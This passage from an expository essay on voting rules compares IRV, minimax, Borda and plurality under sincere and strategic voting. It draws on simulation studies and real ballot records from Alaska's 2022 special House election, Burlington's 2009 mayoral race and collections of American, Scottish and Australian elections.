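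| Wolk and colleagues | An approval poll with a small error | Everyone responds once | Higher where the strategy pays |
| Hayes | Small groups are well informed | They reach a Nash equilibrium | Plurality can overtake Borda |
| Emery and Wilson | Nothing at first | They reason about which ballots others will discard | Slightly lower under Borda |

Emery and Wilson conclude that strategic voting tends to help when voters know a lot about one another, and that simple attempts at manipulation usually make the result worse. The table mostly fits that pattern. But burying under minimax shows that well-informed voters can do harm if only one side is strategic, so the result also depends on whether the other voters can respond.

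### Sincere quality and resistance to strategy

Since strategic scores depend on so many assumptions, a reformer might prefer a rule that does well with sincere ballots and rarely gives anyone a reason to vote insincerely. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) compares 54 rules on both criteria. It argues that the results of a highly manipulable rule are harder to predict because the assumption of sincere voting is less plausible.

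Their largest dataset came from the Politbarometer, a regular survey in which Germans rate politicians. They treated every set of three politicians from the same survey as an election, which gave them 126,637 elections. They measured how often the candidate with the highest total rating won when everyone voted sincerely, and how often no coalition could have gained by changing its ballots. Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses IRV.

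The last column of the table follows from the other two. If strategic voting changes the winner only in manipulable elections, the best candidate must still win at least the share of elections given in that column, even if every manipulation replaces the best candidate with a worse one.

| Rule | Best candidate wins, sincere ballots | No coalition could gain | Best candidate wins, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
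| Borda | 95.4% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| IRV | 94.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% | 67.8% |

With sincere ballots, less than one percentage point separates the top four rules, so even a small effect of strategic voting could change their order. Successful manipulation could lower IRV's score by at most two points, compared with almost 38 for Borda, so IRV's score with sincere voters is a fairly reliable guide to its score with strategic voters here.

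The worst case is too pessimistic for plurality, where many manipulations would unite supporters of similar candidates behind the better one. It can also be too optimistic because it leaves out strategies that backfire, such as burying C in the first invented electorate.

Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend Condorcet-Hare as the best combination of electing the best candidate and resisting manipulation. Approval voting would elect the best candidate in an extra 0.2% of elections, but would make another 26% manipulable. Range voting elects the best candidate every time if voters honestly report their utilities, but coalitions could manipulate it in 82% of elections. The results were similar for American survey data and an eight-dimensional spatial model, but differed more in a one-dimensional model.

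They do not claim to have measured the harm from strategic voting. They note that compromising under plurality may raise or lower total utility in a single election, while successful burying under Borda probably lowers it. They add that if voters habitually compromise, a better third party may never get to challenge the two largest, and those two have less reason to perform well. A simulation that scores separate elections with a fixed set of candidates would miss this long-term harm, even if compromising improved every score.

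### Which sincere scores are too high?

For plurality, sincere scores are probably too low when several similar candidates split the vote and reliable polls show which of them is strongest. They are too high if voters switch to front-runners who became prominent for reasons unrelated to their appeal. Plurality's usual last place in simulations is therefore less certain than it looks, and both Hayes and Quinn found conditions under which plurality overtook another rule.

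IRV's scores from simulations with sincere voters could be too low or too high. They are too low where center squeezes are common and voters know enough to compromise, and too high where push-overs succeed or voters abandon their favorites out of habit. The fall from 78% to 39% in Smith's simulation is a poor estimate of this error because it comes from the random choice of front-runners. In electorates like the German survey contests, where a coalition can seldom gain from strategic voting under IRV, the sincere score should be nearly right.

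Simulations with sincere voters are more likely to overstate Minimax's scores than understate them, because the scores have little room to rise. The size of the error depends on how often voters bury strong rivals. Wolk and colleagues found negative incentives for burying, which suggests that voters might learn to avoid it. Minimax stayed at or near the top in their simulations, so its lead over IRV and plurality does not depend on every voter being sincere. It could still fall behind IRV if burying became common.

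Borda's scores with sincere voters are the most likely to be much too high. Borda has as little room to improve as minimax and is far easier to manipulate. Burying can even elect a candidate whom almost nobody wants. Lehtinen's results are a reason not to treat every strategic Borda ballot as harmful, and very cautious voters would rarely change the result. But a lead over minimax of a few tenths of a percentage point with sincere ballots, as in the German data, is no reason to expect Borda to do better in a contested election.

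## What changes when polls, campaigns and candidates respond to the rule?

Polls, parties and campaigns can influence voters who then rank the candidates sincerely. Suppose a voter in the first electorate sees only L and R in the television debates. By election day she may know nothing about C and leave C unranked, or R's campaign may have persuaded her that R is better than C. Her ballot is sincere in both cases, but the campaign shaped her knowledge and opinions, and the voting rule may have affected the campaign.

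A standard simulation leaves out how polls, campaigns and candidates respond to the rule. It fixes each voter's preferences in advance and assumes that she votes, ranks every candidate and knows where they all stand. It also uses the same candidates, in the same positions, for every rule. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change the scores even if every voter is sincere.

For example, if a campaign persuaded six of R's supporters to prefer C, IRV would elect C. Fixing voters' preferences in advance does not in itself favor any rule, but it matters if some rules give candidates more reason than others to win over their opponents' supporters.

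### Sincere ballots that leave candidates out

Short ballots, which earlier sections treated as a tactic, can also change results when voters have no strategy in mind. In the first electorate, C wins under minimax because supporters of L and R rank C second. If 23 of R's 36 supporters rank only R, C's 61 to 39 lead over L becomes a 39 to 38 defeat. L then beats both rivals on the ballots and wins under minimax, although 61 of the 100 voters still prefer C to L. IRV elects L in either case. The Borda count still elects C, by 102 points to 90, if unranked candidates get no points.

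McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, tested how much this matters. They were responding to a 2024 study in which Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated ideal voters and found that Condorcet methods elected much more moderate candidates than IRV. Both teams used a survey in which more than 50,000 Americans described their political views. McCune and colleagues used the answers to place 100,001 voters per state on a line of length 1, from very liberal to very conservative. In one version, they moved most self-described centrists toward the party each centrist favored, which left two camps. They ran 100,000 simulated elections per state for each kind of voter behavior, with three or four voters picked at random as the candidates in each election.

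The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter, with four candidates and two camps. The Condorcet method is minimax.

| How voters behave | Minimax winner | IRV winner | Extra distance under IRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks all four | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Leave out distant candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Leave out candidates at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
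| Stay home if no candidate is close | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Misjudge candidates' positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Leave out distant candidates, stay home and misjudge | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

In the second row, voters ranked only candidates within 0.26 of them. McCune and colleagues chose this cutoff so that about a third of voters would rank only one candidate, roughly as in real American elections. The gap nearly disappeared because minimax winners moved away from the center, while IRV winners barely moved. With three candidates, the gap shrank less, from 16% to about 10%.

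Assuming complete rankings therefore favors minimax over IRV, but the size of the bias depends on why voters stop ranking. Assuming that voters leave out every candidate beyond a certain distance may exaggerate it. As McCune and colleagues point out, a voter on the far left might rank two distant conservatives to put the worse one last. If voters instead leave out candidates at random, minimax keeps nearly half its advantage. In one set of Michigan elections, minimax and IRV elected winners who were, on average, about equally far from the median voter, but the two rules chose different winners about 35% of the time.

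Voters might also rank more candidates under a Condorcet method once they learned that lower rankings always count. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this, and candidates might encourage the opposite. If about 8,500 more Palin supporters had ranked only Palin in Alaska's special election, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner on the ballots. Palin encouraged her supporters to rank only her, although she had no real incentive to do so under IRV, and 36% of them did.

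In the two-camp elections with four candidates and all three complications included, the Bucklin rule had the most moderate winners in 29 states (counting the District of Columbia), Borda in 21, IRV in Vermont, and minimax in none. But these voters never buried a candidate, so the result does not show how Borda performs under burying, its main weakness.

Voters' mistakes about the candidates changed more than half of the ballots in four-candidate elections but hardly changed the averages, because each voter's errors were independent and mostly canceled out. Errors would not cancel out if a campaign misled everyone in the same direction, or if many voters knew little about one candidate. Such widespread ignorance works like truncation and would do the most damage to a compromise candidate who depends on second choices.

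### Limits on the number of rankings

Some rankings are short because officials limit how many candidates voters can rank. Oakland has allowed three, Alaska four and New York City five. With a limit of one, IRV is the same as plurality. In the second electorate, A wins if voters can rank only one candidate, and B wins if they can rank two.

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg proved in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* that with *k* candidates, as many as *k* − 1 can win under different limits on how many candidates a voter may rank, even if nobody's preferences change. The winner can also alternate between two candidates each time the limit rises by one.

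Ballot length has a less erratic effect in real elections. Shortening the ballots from 168 elections changed the winner in 42 of them, and only one election had three different winners across ballot lengths. Some of these changes are differences between IRV and plurality, because the count includes ballots shortened to a single choice. In simulations with voters and candidates on a line, ballots with three rankings elected the full-ballot winner less than half the time once there were nine candidates. Ballots that ranked more than half the field almost always elected the same winner as full ballots.

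A simulation that lets voters rank every candidate overstates how much IRV differs from plurality in a crowded race where voters may rank only a few. This probably makes IRV look better than it is, since plurality usually scores lower than IRV when voters are sincere.

### Which voters are worth courting?

Candidates also respond to the rule, because it determines whose support helps them. Suppose candidate B can persuade one of two voters. The first ranks A > B > C and might put B first. The second ranks C > A > B and might move B above A, but will always keep C first. Under plurality, only the first voter could help B. Under IRV, either voter could help B in a final round against A, but only the first could also help B survive an earlier round. Under minimax, both would help B equally, because each would add one vote to B's total against A.

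This example comes from *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023), which measures these incentives by simulation. Ogren worked with Wolk and Quinn on their simulation and used the same clustered electorates. The program sorted 72 voters by how much they liked a given candidate and divided them into 24 groups of three. It then made one group like the candidate slightly more or slightly less and checked if this affected whether the candidate won or lost. Ogren scaled the results so that an average voter is worth 1.

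With five candidates and sincere voters, the voters most opposed to a candidate were worth 0.64 under minimax, 0.31 under IRV and almost nothing under plurality. So IRV gives candidates some reason not to alienate their opponents' supporters, but only about half as much as minimax does.

The differences grew with the number of candidates. Ogren also measured how uneven the incentives were, with zero meaning that all voters are equally worth courting. As the number of candidates increased from three to ten, unevenness rose from 0.178 to 0.287 under plurality and from 0.114 to 0.172 under IRV. It fell from 0.080 to 0.028 under STAR, and also fell under minimax.

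The differences were much smaller when voters took viability into account, because opposed voters became more valuable under IRV and plurality. Ogren assumed minimax voters would stay sincere. The measure also leaves out donations, volunteers and the benefit of doing well in polls. Donors and volunteers are mostly a candidate's strongest supporters, so the measure probably understates how much reason real candidates have to court their base under every rule.

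If appealing to opponents leads candidates to adopt policies that more people like, simulations with fixed candidates understate minimax's advantage over IRV and IRV's advantage over plurality.

### Does IRV make politics more moderate?

Supporters of IRV often say it favors moderates, and this is provably true in one simple model. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2024), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, spread voters evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and assumed they rank all the candidates from nearest to farthest. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, IRV always elects someone from that zone.

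To see why, suppose the count has left only one candidate, X, in the zone. If X has rivals on both sides, X gets every voter between the two points halfway to the nearest rival on each side. That stretch is half the distance between those two rivals, who are more than 2/3 apart, so X has more than a third of the votes. With three or more candidates left, the one in last place has at most a third, so X survives. Once X has rivals on only one side, X has more than half the votes and wins.

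Plurality has no such zone. With enough candidates in the right places, almost any position can win, however extreme.

"Moderate" is defined broadly enough here to include a candidate at 0.2, who has 80% of voters on one side. Condorcet methods do better in this model because they always elect the candidate closest to the middle. IRV's effect also reverses if the electorate is polarized enough. Suppose candidates stand at 0, 1/2 and 1, and each outer quarter of the line contains more than a third of the voters. The middle candidate is closest only to the voters between 1/4 and 3/4, who are less than a third of the electorate, and is eliminated first. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that in such an electorate, IRV cannot elect a moderate if both extremes have a candidate.

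The proof takes the candidates' positions as given. In *Politics Transformed*, Buisseret and Prato (2022) let candidates choose their positions. In their model, A and B compete for a divided majority, while C has a loyal minority. A has more core supporters than B. A and B can each appeal either to their core supporters or to a group of moderates whose preference is uncertain. Voters are sincere, but they rank only the candidates they like enough and stay home if there are none.

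An example with invented numbers shows how IRV could push A away from the center. C's supporters cast 41 votes, B's cast 8 and the moderates cast 25. A's core supporters cast 35 if A appeals to them, but only 31 if A appeals to the moderates. Under plurality, A can't beat C without the moderates, so A appeals to them. Under IRV, A has to finish ahead of B first. If A appeals to the moderates and they still prefer B, B leads A by 33 to 31 and A is eliminated. If A appeals to core supporters instead, A leads B by 35 to 33 without the moderates. B is eliminated, and A beats C if at least seven more of B's 33 ballots transfer to A than to C.

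Buisseret and Prato conclude that IRV can make the stronger candidate more extreme when B's base is small, partisans are strongly attached to their candidate or voters are not very engaged. The weaker candidate always has at least as much reason to moderate under IRV as under plurality. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and it assumes a larger base for C than my example does. Its assumptions together appear to rule out the case in which A prefers core supporters under IRV, so I would treat the stronger candidate's move to the extreme as a possible mechanism, not an established tendency.

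The two results are compatible. Tomlinson and colleagues show who wins from a given set of candidates when everyone votes and ranks them all. Buisseret and Prato ask which positions candidates would choose when turnout depends on enthusiasm. IRV could elect the more moderate of the available candidates while giving some of them a reason to become less moderate. Assuming fixed positions therefore doesn't clearly favor either IRV or plurality, but it probably disadvantages Condorcet methods. Ogren cites simulations by Robinette in which candidates converged on the center under Condorcet methods but avoided the exact center under IRV.

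VSE could not measure such a benefit, because it compares the winner only with the other candidates in the race. Suppose one rule attracts candidates with total utilities of 40, 50 and 60 points and elects the best, while another attracts candidates with 70, 75 and 80 points and elects the middle one. The first rule scores 100% and the second 0%, although the second gives voters 15 more points of utility.

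### Who runs?

In the first electorate, R could stop L from winning under IRV by withdrawing, because C would then beat L by 61 to 39. A losing candidate can also change the winner by entering. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. A wins under any of the main rules. Then D, a close ally of B, enters, and everyone ranks D just below B, so the 60 rank A > B > D and the 40 rank B > D > A. B now wins under the Borda count, with 140 points to A's 120, but A still wins under plurality, IRV and minimax.

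Green-Armytage estimated how often such opportunities arise when voters are sincere, using the spatial model with 99 voters and four dimensions. Candidates, like voters, preferred winners close to their own position. The table shows how often at least one candidate could get a better result by leaving a five-candidate race, and how often at least one of five outsiders could do so by entering a two-candidate race and losing.

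| Rule | Leaving helps | Entering helps |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 25.1% | 0.8% |
| IRV | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Minimax | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Borda | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Minimax does well because removing a candidate does not affect the head-to-head contests between the others, so a Condorcet winner is still the Condorcet winner after a loser drops out. IRV's advantage over plurality almost disappears in very large fields. With 35 candidates, dropping out helped in 64% of elections under IRV and 65% under plurality.

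A candidate who could win may also restrain the others just by threatening to run. Buisseret and Prato describe a model by Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak in which two candidates stand on opposite sides of the center. A centrist who entered would be everyone's first or second choice. Under plurality, the centrist would need the most first choices to win, but under IRV they would only need to avoid finishing last. The two candidates therefore can't move as far apart under IRV without prompting a centrist to run.

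Simulations with a fixed set of candidates understate how well plurality performs, because parties have long responded to vote-splitting by holding primaries and persuading similar candidates to withdraw. If only two candidates remain, plurality elects the same winner as every other rule in the table, though a better candidate may have withdrawn. Fixing the set of candidates also somewhat understates how well IRV performs and hardly affects the results for minimax. It overstates how well Borda performs, because a party could gain under Borda by running extra candidates.

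### Polls that create their own front-runners

Suppose the first electorate votes under plurality, and everyone relies on a published poll. If the poll shows L and R leading, C's supporters choose between them and L wins 51 to 49. If it shows L and C leading, R's supporters switch to C, who wins 61 to 39. Either way, the two candidates shown leading finish first and second, so the poll looks accurate.

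Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as a result in which voters act on their preferences and their beliefs about which candidates are in contention, and the result justifies those beliefs. They proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists and that the set of equilibria can differ substantially between rules. Under a single rule, the same preferences can lead to different winners depending on voters' beliefs, but a simulation with sincere voters produces only one.

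Under IRV, this feedback is weaker. R's supporters who believe that only L and C can win don't need to abandon R, because their ballots will pass to C if R is eliminated. But their belief that C can win comes true only if at least six of them act on it by compromising.

Under minimax, if a poll wrongly named L and R as the leaders, voters would have no reason to change their ballots, because every ballot already counts in the contest between those two. C would still win. But C could lose if enough of C's supporters ranked L or R first anyway, as the voters in Smith's simulation did.

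People do seem to coordinate in this way. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, had groups vote repeatedly in the laboratory under plurality, approval voting or Borda. By the end of a series, most of a group's votes fitted a single equilibrium, but different groups settled on different equilibria. Plurality usually produced a two-way race, while close three-way races were common under approval voting and Borda. Under all three rules, a candidate who would have lost to each rival head-to-head occasionally won.

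Real voters may not coordinate fully on two candidates. Myatt (2007), in *Theory of Strategic Voting*, points out that equilibria in which two candidates get all the votes depend on the assumption that everyone has the same information about the race. When polls disagree, or voters read different ones, some supporters of a third candidate have reason to keep voting for that candidate.

Leaving out polls affects plurality's score most, but the direction depends on which candidates the polls identify as leaders. If everyone votes for whichever of the two leaders they prefer, a Condorcet winner wins whenever that candidate is one of the two. Sincere plurality elects L in the first electorate and A in the second. Neither is the Condorcet winner, so polls could only improve the result in these two cases. Whether they did would depend partly on what pollsters asked. In the first electorate, a poll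 of first choices would identify L and R as the leaders and help elect L, while a poll of head-to-head contests would show C beating both.

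## Can ballots from real elections check the simulations?

Simulated voters depend on a researcher's assumptions, which may be wrong. Election offices have published the rankings from hundreds of real IRV elections. Researchers can use these records to work out who would have won each two-way contest, whether IRV elected the Condorcet winner, and whether some group of voters could have got a better result by voting differently. But they have to assume the rankings are sincere, because the ballots don't show whether they are.

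### Alaska, August 2022

Alaskans adopted IRV in a 2020 referendum and first used it statewide in August 2022, to fill the US House seat of Don Young, who had died in office. Mary Peltola won, becoming the first Democrat to win statewide in nearly fifteen years (*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, 2026). *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) gives the official count.

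| Candidate | First choices | Votes from Begich | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Peltola (Democrat) | 75,799 | 15,467 | 91,266 |
| Sarah Palin (Republican) | 58,973 | 27,053 | 86,026 |
| Nick Begich (Republican) | 53,810 | | |

The other 11,290 Begich ballots ranked nobody else, so they did not count in the final round. Peltola therefore had 51.5% of the final-round vote but 48.4% of the 188,582 ballots.

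The count in Alaska's 2022 special House election never used the second choices of Peltola's and Palin's supporters, but *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) recovered them from the ballot record.

| First choice | Peltola second | Palin second | Begich second | Nobody second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | | 4,645 | 47,407 | 23,747 |
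| Palin | 3,652 | | 34,049 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 15,467 | 27,053 | | 11,290 |

Begich beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,618 and Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, so he was the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices. The same researchers' later survey of American elections mistakenly gives the result for Begich against Peltola as 93,052 to 79,558, but the ballots it lists add up to 87,888 and 79,446.

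The election was a center squeeze like the one in the first invented electorate. If the three candidates stand on a line with Begich in the middle, no sincere voter should rank him last. Only 6% of voters who ranked at least two candidates put him last.

Palin led Begich by 5,163 first choices, so 2,582 of her supporters, or about 4%, could have eliminated her by ranking Begich first. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by the same 87,859 to 79,451. Peltola could also have lost by gaining first-choice votes. If 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won.

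Palin's supporters could have gained by compromising, but that doesn't show that they noticed. Graham-Squire and McCune think this was the only election in their survey where voters might have worked out that they should compromise, since there were just three candidates and Palin was a nationally known, polarizing figure. They conclude that Palin's supporters seemingly didn't. The ballots can't settle how many did, because a ballot from a Palin supporter who ranked Begich first looks the same as one from a sincere Begich supporter.

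The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, which suggests that few of her supporters had learned from August to vote strategically. This is a weak test, though, because Peltola had gained support and was the Condorcet winner in November, so Palin's supporters could not have elected Begich by compromising.

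### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, had a similar result in its 2009 election for mayor. With three candidates left, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss 2,982 and the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. In head-to-head comparisons using the same ballots, however, Montroll beat Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

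Wright's supporters were in the same position as Palin's. If 372 of the 1,513 who ranked Montroll second and Kiss last had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have won.

The city later repealed IRV, but the ballots do not support plurality as a remedy. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) points out that Wright would have won under plurality, even though he loses to both of the others head-to-head.

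### How often does IRV elect the Condorcet winner?

Alaska and Burlington are famous partly because such results are rare. Todd and Volić collected ballots to test a new Condorcet method, and their paper includes a recent count of how often real elections have a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998 to 2024 | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
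| Australia, state and local | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The American collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. In the collection's 536 elections with a Condorcet winner, IRV failed to elect that candidate only in Alaska and Burlington. The Scottish elections mostly filled several seats at once, so they are better evidence about how voters rank candidates than about single-winner IRV.

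Another collection gives similar results. *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, describes about 4,000 ranked elections, some 2,000 of them political, in which IRV and Condorcet methods agreed overwhelmingly. The institute's researchers also generated millions of artificial elections from survey data, and in these Condorcet methods looked slightly better than IRV.

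In many of these contests, one candidate had a majority of first choices, and plurality, IRV and minimax always elect such a candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune therefore left these elections out and examined 182 American elections from 2004 to 2022 that went past the first round. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 181 that had one, or 1.1%. About two thirds of the 182 took place in New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland, so the result depends largely on the politics of a few cities.

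These counts don't fit impartial culture, under which about 9% of large three-candidate elections have no Condorcet winner. Spatial models come much closer. Quinn considered a rate of about 2% realistic, but the rate in American elections was 0.4%.

Center squeezes were also much rarer in the real counts than in many spatial simulations. In an elsim rerun of Merrill's simulations with three widely spread candidates, IRV missed 6% of Condorcet winners. At that rate, it would have missed about 32 of the 536 Condorcet winners in the American elections instead of two. Even the rate in Merrill's most favorable case for IRV, with five candidates and four uncorrelated dimensions, implies about 16 misses. Chance can't explain the gap, since two misses in 536 would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.3%.

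One reason may be that simulated candidates are too evenly matched. Programs usually draw candidates at random, while real fields often contain one strong candidate and several weak ones. A simulation can therefore show correctly how a center squeeze works but greatly overestimate how often it happens.

The failures can matter even though they are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune note that Maine uses IRV to allocate its presidential electors, and missing a single Condorcet winner there could matter more than many correct results in city council races. But some people would not call these results failures, since with three candidates IRV misses a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first choices.

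### Would compromising have helped?

Graham-Squire and McCune also looked for elections in which some voters could have gained by compromising. They report six, or 3.3% of the 182, but they describe seven, which would be 3.8%. Durand searched FairVote's ballots, considering every possible coalition, and found a similarly low share of manipulable elections.

The seven cases offer a rough test of whether compromising improves IRV results. In Alaska and Burlington, compromising would have elected the Condorcet winner. In four others, including the race in Pierce County, Washington, and Oakland's 2010 mayoral election, the IRV winner was already the Condorcet winner, so successful compromising would have elected someone a majority liked less. The seventh, a 2021 council race in Minneapolis, had no Condorcet winner.

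Seven elections are too few to settle the question, but they don't support the idea that compromising usually corrects IRV's mistakes. The harmful cases were harder to exploit, however, because the strategy worked only if the number of switchers fell within a limited range. In Alaska and Burlington, it would have worked even if everyone who preferred the Condorcet winner to the IRV winner had ranked the Condorcet winner first.

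### Can IRV elect the least popular candidate?

A rule that seldom misses the Condorcet winner might still sometimes elect a very bad candidate. IRV can't elect a candidate who would lose every two-way contest, because such a candidate would lose the final round, and it can't elect the one with the fewest first choices. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, tried four other definitions of the weakest of three candidates:

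- the Borda loser, who has the lowest Borda score
- the Bucklin loser, who has the fewest first and second choices combined, or the fewest first choices if someone has a majority of them
- the candidate with the most last places
- the candidate with the lowest total utility

In one example with 19 voters, six rank *a* > *b* > *c*, eight rank *b* > *c* > *a*, four rank *c* > *a* > *b* and one ranks *c* > *b* > *a*. Candidate *c* has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, and *a* then beats *b* by 10 to 9. But *a* has the lowest Borda score, with 16 points to 23 for *b* and 18 for *c*. It is also the Bucklin loser and has the most last places.

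To find out how often this happens, McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters for each of several spatial models. In one version, every voter ranked all three candidates. In the other, each voter had a 35% chance of ranking only their favorite, which matches the median share of voters who rank only one candidate in American three-candidate elections, excluding races where someone has more than 70% of first choices.

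The table shows how often IRV elected the weakest candidate. In each cell, the first figure is for complete ballots and the second is for the version with short ballots, where unranked candidates share the leftover Borda points equally.

| Simulated electorate | Lowest utility | Borda loser | Bucklin loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, one camp | 0.2% / 1.4% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| One dimension, two equal camps | 0.7% / 9.8% | 8.9% / 2.3% | 0% / 0% |
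| One dimension, camps of 60% and 40% | 3.7% / 3.7% | 1.7% / 1.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Two dimensions, one camp | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.9% / 0.5% |
| Two dimensions, each split equally | 2.7% / 21.2% | 12.1% / 0.3% | 2.2% / 3.7% |

Most of the rates are low. With complete ballots, IRV elected the candidate with the most last-place rankings in at most 8.5% of these elections, and that maximum again occurred in the electorate split along both dimensions. McCune and Wilson calculated limits of 2.8% for the Borda loser and 7.2% for the Bucklin loser under impartial culture.

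In polarized electorates, short ballots made IRV elect the Borda loser less often but the candidate with the lowest utility much more often. Vote-splitting probably explains the increase in lowest-utility winners. Suppose the left and the right have 50 voters each, and two left-wing candidates get 30 and 20 votes while the only right-wing candidate gets 50. If all 20 ballots transfer to the stronger left-wing candidate when the weaker one drops out, the final round is tied, and a few moderates decide it in favor of whichever finalist is closer to the center. If 35% of those ballots rank nobody else, even an extreme right-wing candidate wins 50 to 43.

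In Alaska, two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola. When Begich was eliminated, 11,290 of his ballots were exhausted, more than Palin's margin of defeat. But ballot exhaustion probably didn't decide the final round. If those ballots had split between Palin and Peltola as the rest of Begich's did, Palin would still have lost by about 2,200 votes.

### Comparing the weak winners

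McCune and Wilson then looked for weak winners in real elections. They counted both the actual ballots and a completed set, which assumed that voters who ranked only one candidate shared the second choices of that candidate's other supporters. In the Scottish data, they kept only one candidate per party to make the elections more like single-winner contests. Each cell gives the figure for completed ballots first, then the figure for actual ballots.

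| Collection | Elections | Borda loser won | Bucklin loser won |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 401 | 0.2% / 0% | 2.2% / 0.5% |
| Australia | 325 | 0.3% / 0% | 3.4% / 0% |
| Scotland | 1,128 | 1.4% / 0.2% | 3.3% / 1.4% |

Real ballots support the finding from simulations that IRV rarely elects the weakest candidate by these two measures. They don't show the 9% to 12% rates at which Borda losers won in simulations of the most polarized electorates with complete ballots. Earlier studies found that monotonicity failures were much more common in models than in real elections, but McCune and Wilson found no such consistent gap for weak winners.

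The results also show where a one-dimensional model is too simple. If voters and candidates lie on a line and everyone ranks all three candidates, IRV can never elect the Bucklin loser. Yet with incomplete ballots filled in, IRV elected the Bucklin loser in nine American elections and 11 Australian ones. The method of filling in ballots may have created some of these cases, since with the actual ballots there were only two in the United States and none in Australia.

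The individual cases include more center squeezes. In the 2021 election for mayor of Hunters Hill, Australia, IRV missed the Condorcet winner and elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score, when unranked candidates get one point each. The same happened in a 2021 multi-seat council race in Moab, Utah. But in Lismore, Australia, in 2015, the candidate with the lowest Borda score by this method won and was also the Condorcet winner, so a candidate can be weak by one definition and strong by another.

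Fewer than 200 of the elections had exactly three candidates. For the others, McCune and Wilson ran the IRV count until three candidates remained. This could remove a broadly liked candidate before the test began, and it leaves more ballots with only one ranking than a true three-candidate race would.

Real ballots also can't test the simulations' highest rate, 21.2% for the candidate with the lowest utility. Ranked ballots don't record how much voters would gain or lose from each result, so no number of them can confirm a voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) score.

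### Strategic votes hidden in the record

A ballot record may show no center squeezes because voters have already compromised. In the first invented electorate, for example, IRV elects C if six of R's supporters compromise. A researcher examining the ballots would see that IRV elected the Condorcet winner but could not tell that sincere votes would have elected L.

A push-over leaves the opposite impression. Suppose four of A's supporters in the second electorate rank C > A > B, so B drops out and A wins. On the ballots, B still beats A by 52 to 48 and C by 70 to 30. The ballots would look like those of a center squeeze with sincere voters, although sincere ballots would have elected B.

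Center squeezes may therefore be rare in real elections because sincere voting would produce few of them, or because voters prevent some by voting strategically. There is laboratory and survey evidence that some people rank a second choice first, so we can't safely assume that cast ballots are sincere. The rarity of visible failures is still good evidence that IRV usually elects the Condorcet winner according to the ballots cast, but it is weaker evidence about how IRV would perform if everyone voted sincerely.

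### Preferences missing from short ballots

Researchers call a candidate the Condorcet winner on the ballots if more voters ranked that candidate above each rival than below. Each comparison excludes voters who ranked neither candidate. Begich's 87,859 votes against Peltola were only 46.6% of all ballots, because 21,272 people ranked only Palin.

Peltola probably wouldn't have overtaken Begich even if the Palin supporters who ranked only Palin had ranked a second candidate. She would have needed about 70% of them, but only 10% of the Palin supporters who did rank a second candidate chose her. Such estimates assume that people who rank one candidate are like those who rank more, though some may have had no further preference.

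Some ballots are incomplete because the rules limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Such limits kept voters from ranking the whole field in 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections. The winner had less than a majority of all ballots in 57 of those 72 elections, compared with 38 of the other 110.

The missing rankings seem to have less effect on who wins under IRV. *Simpler Than You Think* tested several ways of completing exhausted ballots in 110 elections in New York, Alaska and Portland, Oregon, and found that completing them was very unlikely to change the result in 107. But minimax depends on the two-way results, and this finding doesn't show that those would stay the same if the ballots were completed.

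### Recounting the ballots under another rule

Comparing IRV with another rule on the same ballots assumes that nobody would have voted differently. Sometimes the ballots also lack information that the other rule needs. Clelland tried to work out who would have won in Alaska under approval voting, assuming that all voters would approve of their first choice and none would approve of their last. Any of the three candidates could have won, depending on how many voters also approved of their second choice. Begich could have had 53,810 to 135,266 approvals, Peltola 75,799 to 94,918, and Palin 58,973 to 90,671.

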